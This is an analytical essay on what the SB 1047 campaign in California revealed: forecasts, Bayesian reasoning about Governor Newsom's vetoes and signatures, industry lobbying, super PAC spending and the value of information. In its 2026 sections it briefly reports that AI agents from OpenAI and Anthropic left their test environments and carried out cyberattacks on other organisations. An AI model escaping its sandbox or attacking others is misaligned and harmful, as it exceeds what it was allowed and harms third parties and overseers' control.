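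Expert forecasts are useful because they force people to consider each step of a bill's passage separately. A panel of lobbyists, reporters and former staff could have given separate probabilities for the Appropriations committees, the floor votes and the governor's signature. They could also have answered conditional questions, such as how likely Newsom would be to sign if both Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill. Large disagreements among them would have shown where further research was worthwhile.

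Forecasts can also test claims about a law's effects. On one of the Manifold questions listed with *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?*, traders gave a 12 per cent chance that, if the bill passed, at least two AI organisations would move significant operations out of California and blame it. On another, they gave a 61 per cent chance that by January 2027 somebody would release an open model that SB 1047 would have covered. So they doubted the threat to leave but took the open-source problem seriously. However, these estimates came from small groups playing mostly for fun. On the same list, traders gave SB 942 only a 61 per cent chance of becoming law, although no Assembly member had voted against it, which suggests that few traders were paying attention to some questions.

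### Guarding against hindsight

Knowing that Newsom vetoed SB 1047 makes it easy to pick out his earlier vetoes as precedents. The cryptocurrency bill now seems an obvious one, but the traders who discussed his likely decision in September 2024 did not mention it. They argued about Pelosi, the technology companies and the presidency. Had he signed SB 1047, the children's bill and the data broker bill would seem the obvious precedents, and the 15 per cent veto rate would seem to have been a good guide.

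By January, it was already almost certain that the legislature would not override a veto and that trade groups would oppose the bill. There had been no override in 44 years, and trade groups had fought nearly every comparable bill. But Newsom's record was about as consistent with signing the bill as with vetoing it. The veto therefore could not have been predicted with much confidence, even though his later explanation closely matches his earlier ones.

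The percentages below are rough judgements about what the evidence justified at the end of January 2024. The last row covers the question most people wanted the campaign to answer, which is not one of the five lessons.

| Lesson | Evidence available beforehand | Confidence it would have justified |
|---|---|---|
| Voters approve of AI safety rules | National polls from 2023 | About 95% that most would approve in a fairly worded poll; little basis for saying how much they would care |
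| A Democratic legislature passes a Democratic author's bill | About 40% of all bills reached the governor in 2023; Democrats almost never voted no | About 95% if the bill reached the floor; 60–70% from introduction |
| The governor decides | No override since 1979, even of bills that had passed by two thirds | Above 99% |
| Trade groups oppose | The fights over privacy and children's online services | About 95% for the associations; little better than even for a developer such as OpenAI |
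| Open-source developers object to liability | The EU AI Act negotiations and the history of Section 230 | About 90% |
| Newsom would veto the bill if it reached him | A veto rate of about 15%; two vetoes and two signatures on major technology bills | 25–50% |

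## What only the campaign could show, and how far one case can be trusted

When no particular law is close to passing, a company or advocacy group can praise AI regulation without risking anything or committing to anything. Economists call this "cheap talk". It can be honest, especially if speaker and listener want the same thing, but a company that might have to obey a law has reason to sound more willing to be regulated than it is. After the Senate passed SB 1047 in May 2024, companies and groups had something to lose whether they spoke or kept quiet. Several then took positions that would have been hard to guess from their earlier statements.

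### OpenAI after Altman's testimony

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that government intervention would be critical to reducing the risks of increasingly powerful models. When Senator John Kennedy asked which rules he would write, Altman proposed an agency to license any project above a certain scale of capability, safety standards that included tests for abilities such as self-replication, and audits by independent experts. SB 1047 would have required less, since developers would not have needed a licence, but OpenAI opposed it fifteen months after the hearing.

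OpenAI did not strictly contradict itself, because Altman had asked Congress for a federal agency and the company's 2024 letter objected to regulation by a state. But Altman did not say in his testimony whether OpenAI would accept a weaker law from California if Congress passed nothing, and by 2024 that was the choice the company faced in practice.

An interviewer could have asked OpenAI that question in 2023, but its executives would have had little reason to answer. They had no bill to read and did not know what Congress would do. A plain "no" would also have spoiled the impression Altman had just made in Washington. Even in 2024, the company waited until a week before the Assembly vote to publicly oppose the bill.

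### Anthropic's terms

A survey in 2023 would probably have found that Anthropic favoured sensible regulation and disliked needless burdens, which is true of nearly every company. Anthropic's letter of July 2024 was far more useful because it named the clauses the company wanted changed. No company could have written such a list before the bill was drafted, and few would have had their lawyers write one for a bill with no chance of passing.

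In a recent example from Illinois, State Senator Rachel Ventura shared her AI bills with Apple, Google and the trade association TechNet, and told Transformer (*AI's next big blue battleground*) that she had received no meaningful response. One of the bills would open AI developers to class action lawsuits, so the companies presumably had views on it. Her office later said it had been trying to arrange meetings with the lobbyists.

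Even Anthropic's list of requests was only an indirect guide to what the company would accept, because negotiators usually ask for more than they need. Wiener met about half of the requests, and Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Astral Codex Ten counted this as support, although the company never endorsed the bill. Anthropic's limit became roughly clear only when it reacted to actual amendments, which an interviewer cannot offer.

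### Objections that outlived their amendments

When a bill's author removes a clause that a critic attacked, the critic's next move is evidence of how much the clause mattered. A survey can ask whether someone would support the bill without the clause, but a respondent who says yes can find another objection later. The National Venture Capital Association objected to the bill's criminal liability in August 2024 and still asked for a veto in September, after the bill's author had removed it.

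Many supporters concluded that the objections were pretexts. Lovely argued that much of the industry did not want to be liable for its models, could not say so openly, and often attacked versions of the bill that did not exist. Astral Codex Ten complained that opponents kept calling the bill a plot by the big AI companies even after three of the biggest had opposed it. It also challenged Dean Ball, who had proposed splitting the bill into smaller parts, to show that even one group of opponents would have changed sides if Wiener had weakened the bill slightly more.

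Reactions to later bills partly answered that challenge. OpenAI supported New York's RAISE Act after Governor Hochul removed its ban on risky releases, and some trade associations softened their opposition when Wiener offered SB 53. So some opponents could accept a frontier law, but only with a much larger concession than "slightly more".

Some critics may also have repeated old objections in good faith because they had read only the early drafts. According to Transformer, which firmly supported the bill, Lofgren, Eshoo, Khanna and others claimed that it would make developers follow guidance that did not exist, when the guidance did exist and the bill did not require anyone to follow it. If Transformer was right, those members may simply have misread the text. Outside observers can't tell whether a critic is mistaken or insincere, so an interview might have been more useful here than the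 campaign, because an interviewer can ask a critic what the current text requires.

### Who would join

Someone planning interviews about a frontier AI bill in 2023 would have had little reason to call an actors' union or the National Organization for Women, but both eventually supported SB 1047. Interviews and surveys can reach only the groups their planner thinks of, while a public campaign also attracts groups nobody approached.

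The campaign also changed opinions. Astral Codex Ten expressed surprise at how fairly two socialist magazines, Jacobin and Current Affairs, treated the bill. People on the left had often accused those who warned of AI catastrophe of advertising the industry by exaggerating the power of its products. Backing a bill that OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed put supporters at odds with the industry. This was evidence against the accusation, and they could not have supplied it in an interview.

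The blog itself gave reasons not to make too much of this. Lovely, who wrote the Jacobin article, already belonged to effective altruism, a movement many of whose members worry about AI. Nathan Robinson, the editor of Current Affairs, said he had changed his mind about AI after using it. The alliance was also partly temporary, since neither the actors' union nor the women's organisation registered support for SB 53 a year later.

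### A test in the stock market

Some opponents had predicted that SB 1047 would devastate the AI industry. If investors had believed this, AI shares should have risen when Newsom vetoed it. Astral Codex Ten reported that Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose by about 0.5 per cent on average, the same as the Nasdaq index. Prediction markets had put the chance of enactment at 33 per cent the day before, so the veto should have returned about a third of whatever value the bill would have destroyed:

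rise in share price ≈ 0.33 × damage from the bill

A bill that would have cost these companies 3 per cent of their value would therefore have produced a rise of only 1 per cent, which is hard to distinguish from an ordinary day's movement. The result is good evidence that the bill would not have devastated these companies, but it is not good evidence against a moderate burden. The evidence is weaker still for start-ups and for OpenAI and Anthropic, which had no publicly traded shares. The blog argued that harm to start-ups would have hurt Nvidia, which sells them chips, but Nvidia also had much larger customers.

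### How little one veto proves

Newsom's veto is the best-known result of the campaign and one of the hardest to interpret. He may reject any binding law on frontier models, he may have rejected only this design, or he may follow the political pressures of the year. Bayes' theorem can be used to update the probabilities of these three hypotheses. Each hypothesis's starting probability is multiplied by the probability of what happened if that hypothesis were true, and the results are then rescaled to add up to one.

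All the numbers in this example are invented, and their only purpose is to show how the reasoning works.

| Hypothesis about Newsom | Starting probability | Chance he vetoes SB 1047 | After the veto | Chance he signs SB 53 | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects any binding frontier law | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Rejects this design | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Follows the pressures of the year | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.32 |

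For the first hypothesis, the calculation after the veto is

(0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.70) = 0.285 / 0.815 ≈ 0.35

The veto changes the probability of each hypothesis by at most five percentage points, because a veto was likely under all three. Someone who concluded in October 2024 that Newsom would never sign a frontier AI law was relying almost entirely on what they had believed before the veto. His signing of SB 53 is much stronger evidence, because it had only a 5 per cent chance under the first hypothesis.

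That conclusion depends on what "binding" means. SB 53 is enforceable, but it adds no duty to prevent harm. If the first hypothesis is instead that Newsom rejects any law with such a duty, he could easily sign SB 53, and the probability of his signing it under this hypothesis might be 0.70 instead of 0.05. With that one change, the final probabilities are about 0.34, 0.44 and 0.22, and his signature is almost no evidence of whether he would accept a duty to prevent harm.

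### A third observation, from 2026

On 18 September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend new AI safety rules, including some he had vetoed two years earlier. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) called this a "change of tune" in response to public alarm, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic left their test environments and attacked other organisations. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) pointed out that the order did not itself require a "kill switch" for dangerous models.

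Newsom's own account fits the third hypothesis well. California Political Review's *Newsom floats prospect of special session or executive action on AI* (2026), a repost of a Politico interview, quotes him as saying his office had been working on the problem since the Hugging Face attack in July. He also said the Trump administration's inaction had spurred him. Unions had been pressing him for months. In February the president of the AFL-CIO, the main national union federation, came to Sacramento to support California's union leader, who accused Newsom of leaving labour out of AI discussions. In the Los Angeles Times' *Unions square off against AI — and Newsom — in push for regulations* (2026), a columnist expected unions to use their influence in the 2028 presidential primary, in which Newsom was likely to run.

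The agencies' recommendations appeared on 18 November. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reported that they would let the state order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous system and require independent auditors to test models. If the three hypotheses gave this outcome chances of 0.05, 0.20 and 0.60, the probabilities of the hypotheses would become about 0.01, 0.40 and 0.59, making the pressures of the year the leading explanation.

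But a 0.20 chance may be too low under the second hypothesis. The recommendations include baseline safety standards for all AI developers, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). That fits Newsom's 2024 complaint that SB 1047 ignored smaller models. His office also presented the proposals as an extension of existing law in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). If the chance is 0.40 instead, the objection to the design leads again, by 0.57 to 0.42.

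The recommendations are also weaker evidence of what Newsom would accept than his decisions on SB 1047 and SB 53. He leaves office in January 2027, so he will probably not have to sign or veto the resulting bills, and as a likely presidential candidate he gains something by making the recommendations.

### One state, one governor, one author, one election year

California is an unusual place to test a law on frontier AI. Many of the companies are based there, Democrats hold large majorities, and the governor cannot negotiate changes to a bill after it has passed. Legislators in New York also passed a strict bill that their governor then weakened. A reporter for Transformer heard that lobbyists were trying the same in Illinois but could not confirm it. All three states have Democratic legislatures. In Florida, the Republican Byron Donalds supported state AI regulation in his 2026 campaign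 for governor, which he won, so the parties are less neatly divided on the subject than the early votes on SB 1047 might suggest.

Newsom's successor may also behave differently. Newsroom America reported that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026), Wiener predicted in February 2026 that the audits dropped from SB 53 could return under the next governor. They returned as a proposal while Newsom was still in office, so even Wiener, the bill's author, underestimated how soon Newsom's position could change.

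Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, so a change of author cannot explain why only one succeeded. Having the same author for both also makes it harder to say how another legislator would have done. A less prominent author might have avoided a public attack from Pelosi, but might also have failed to get 48 votes in the Assembly.

The campaign's results may also reflect conditions in 2024 more than any lasting limit on what politicians will accept. When Newsom vetoed the bill that September, a presidential election was weeks away and few voters were thinking about frontier AI. By November 2026, two thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good. A politician who vetoed a popular safety bill then would have taken a larger risk than Newsom did.

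### The super PACs

Less than a year after the veto, investors and technology companies began to build large super PACs to resist AI regulation. These political committees may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million*). Meta put $65 million into two others that support state candidates, one of them only in California (AllSides, 2026, *Meta drops $65 million into super PACs to boost tech-friendly state candidates*).

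Some of this probably goes back to SB 1047. Pluribus News wrote that the clash over the bill "activated the venture capital industry", including Andreessen Horowitz. Anjney Midha, a partner at the firm, had warned in June 2024 that the bill would set a precedent for other states. Ron Conway, who reportedly lobbied against SB 1047, was an early backer of Leading the Future. In Fox Business' *Meta launches California Super PAC to support pro-AI policy candidates*, Meta said that "Sacramento's regulatory environment" could stifle innovation.

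There were other causes, though. The organisers of Leading the Future modelled it on Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Big Tech Launches $100 Million pro-AI Super PAC*. Meta complained about a flood of state bills rather than any single one. By August 2025 New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act, and Congress had failed to stop the states from regulating AI. The campaign for SB 1047 gave some future donors their first big fight over AI regulation, but they would probably have organised eventually without it.

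Public First, a network that supports stricter rules and gets much of its money from Anthropic, was on the other side. The spending and results below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| 2026 midterm elections | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
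| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Leading the Future's higher success rate does not mean it had more influence. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that both networks largely withdrew from direct support in the general election, and that Leading the Future mostly backed candidates who were expected to win. It had also spent more than $2 million supporting Donalds in Florida before he endorsed the kind of state rules its funders opposed. The network spent over $4 million on a Republican senator who lost in South Carolina, a strongly Republican state.

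Its best-known success was the defeat of Bores, the author of the RAISE Act, in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reported that he blamed AI "oligarchs". Yet Public First had spent almost twice as much to help him, so money alone cannot explain the result. The victory also hurt the group's fundraising. OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that its president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned second donation of $25 million, and in October Conway said he would not give again.

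Wiener won Pelosi's old seat in Congress with more than $3 million in support from Public First Action, a non-profit in the same network. He said the group backed him because he was the first legislator to introduce and pass AI regulation (Newsroom America, *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push*, 2026). SB 1047 therefore probably helped him raise money. It is less clear whether the bill helped him win, since he had represented San Francisco in the state Senate for years.

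The elections have not removed the industry's power to block laws. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the US Senate, so a well-funded group can stop a federal bill with far fewer allies than the bill's supporters need to pass it.

### What else the campaign cost and left behind

Lobbying reports do not show what the campaign cost its supporters. As a rough illustration, ten people working full-time for eight months at $150,000 a year would cost $1 million. Even several times that sum would be small beside the $63 million that Public First spent on the midterms. The time spent may have mattered more than the money, since Wiener and the sponsors could have used those months to work on a lighter bill, which Newsom might have signed a year before SB 53.

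The campaign also left some people on both sides less willing to compromise. Astral Codex Ten argued that Wiener had already weakened the bill a great deal and that the industry had ignored his concessions. When Ball suggested a narrower approach, the blog replied with a socialist slogan: "That already was the compromise." This hostility is easier to trace to SB 1047 than the super PACs are, because the people who expressed it named the bill as the cause.

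Despite these drawbacks, supporters gained a bill text that opponents' lawyers had searched for faults. Wiener reused its less disputed parts in SB 53. Several clauses missing from that law returned in the November 2026 recommendations, as CalMatters' account of them shows.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | 2026 recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to stop models they control | None | Developers must prove they can; the state may order it in an emergency |
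| Outside audits | Every year | None | Mandatory, by auditors with a state licence |
| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Yes | No | Yes, and for former employees |
| Normal deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 48 hours |

The link to SB 53 is direct, but the link to the recommendations is looser, because audits and shutdown rules were common ideas before Wiener wrote his bill, and Altman had asked for audits in 2023. The panel that advised Newsom in 2026 also went further than SB 1047 in some places. For example, it suggested that the state might assign auditors to companies so that auditors would not depend on the goodwill of the developers they test.

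### When is a campaign worth running for what it teaches?

The value of information is how much better one expects to choose after learning something than before, without counting the cost of learning it. For a choice between several actions,

value of information = expected result of choosing after the news − expected result of choosing now

Information has no value for a decision if it could not change the choice.

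The invented numbers about Newsom can illustrate this. Suppose that in 2025 the bill's supporters can either propose a lighter bill in California, worth 40 points to them if he signs it, or work in another state for a certain 15 points. Before the veto, the chance that he would sign a lighter bill is

0.30 × 0.05 + 0.40 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.515

so the California bill is worth about 20.6 points. After the veto the chance falls to 0.486 and the bill is worth 19.4 points. California is the better choice in both cases. The veto was therefore worth nothing as a guide to this decision. It would have mattered only if the work elsewhere had been worth between 19.4 and 20.6 points.

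The lessons supporters learned about individual clauses were more valuable, because they helped Wiener decide what to leave out of SB 53. Legislators in New York and Illinois could use the same lessons without having campaigned for SB 1047, so the campaign was more useful to supporters of regulation as a whole than to its sponsors alone. But such lessons go out of date, and OpenAI's opposition in August 2024, for example, no longer reflected the company's position by December 2025.

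A campaign can also win. Let *p* be the chance of winning, *W* the value of the law, *V* the value of what the campaign would teach beyond cheaper inquiries, and *C* its extra cost, including any lasting hostility. It is worth running if

*p* × *W* + *V* > *C*

Judging by the general base rates available in January 2024, SB 1047 had about a 34 per cent chance of becoming law. At those odds, anyone who thought the law was worth more than three times the cost of the campaign had reason to run the campaign even if they learned nothing from it. Opponents, who considered the law harmful, would have given *W* a negative value.

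The events of 2026 give supporters a reason to value SB 1047 highly. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI attack, and that Wiener called this gap a mistake. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours if the attack had demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. But the bill might not have prevented anything, and the state can respond without it. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents.

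Learning becomes the main reason to campaign only when the chance of winning is small. If *p* is 5 per cent, *W* is 100 points and *C* is 15, the lessons have to be worth more than 10 points to justify the campaign. But a bill with so little chance is unlikely to teach that much, because its opponents can safely ignore it, as most did with SB 294, Wiener's 2023 outline.
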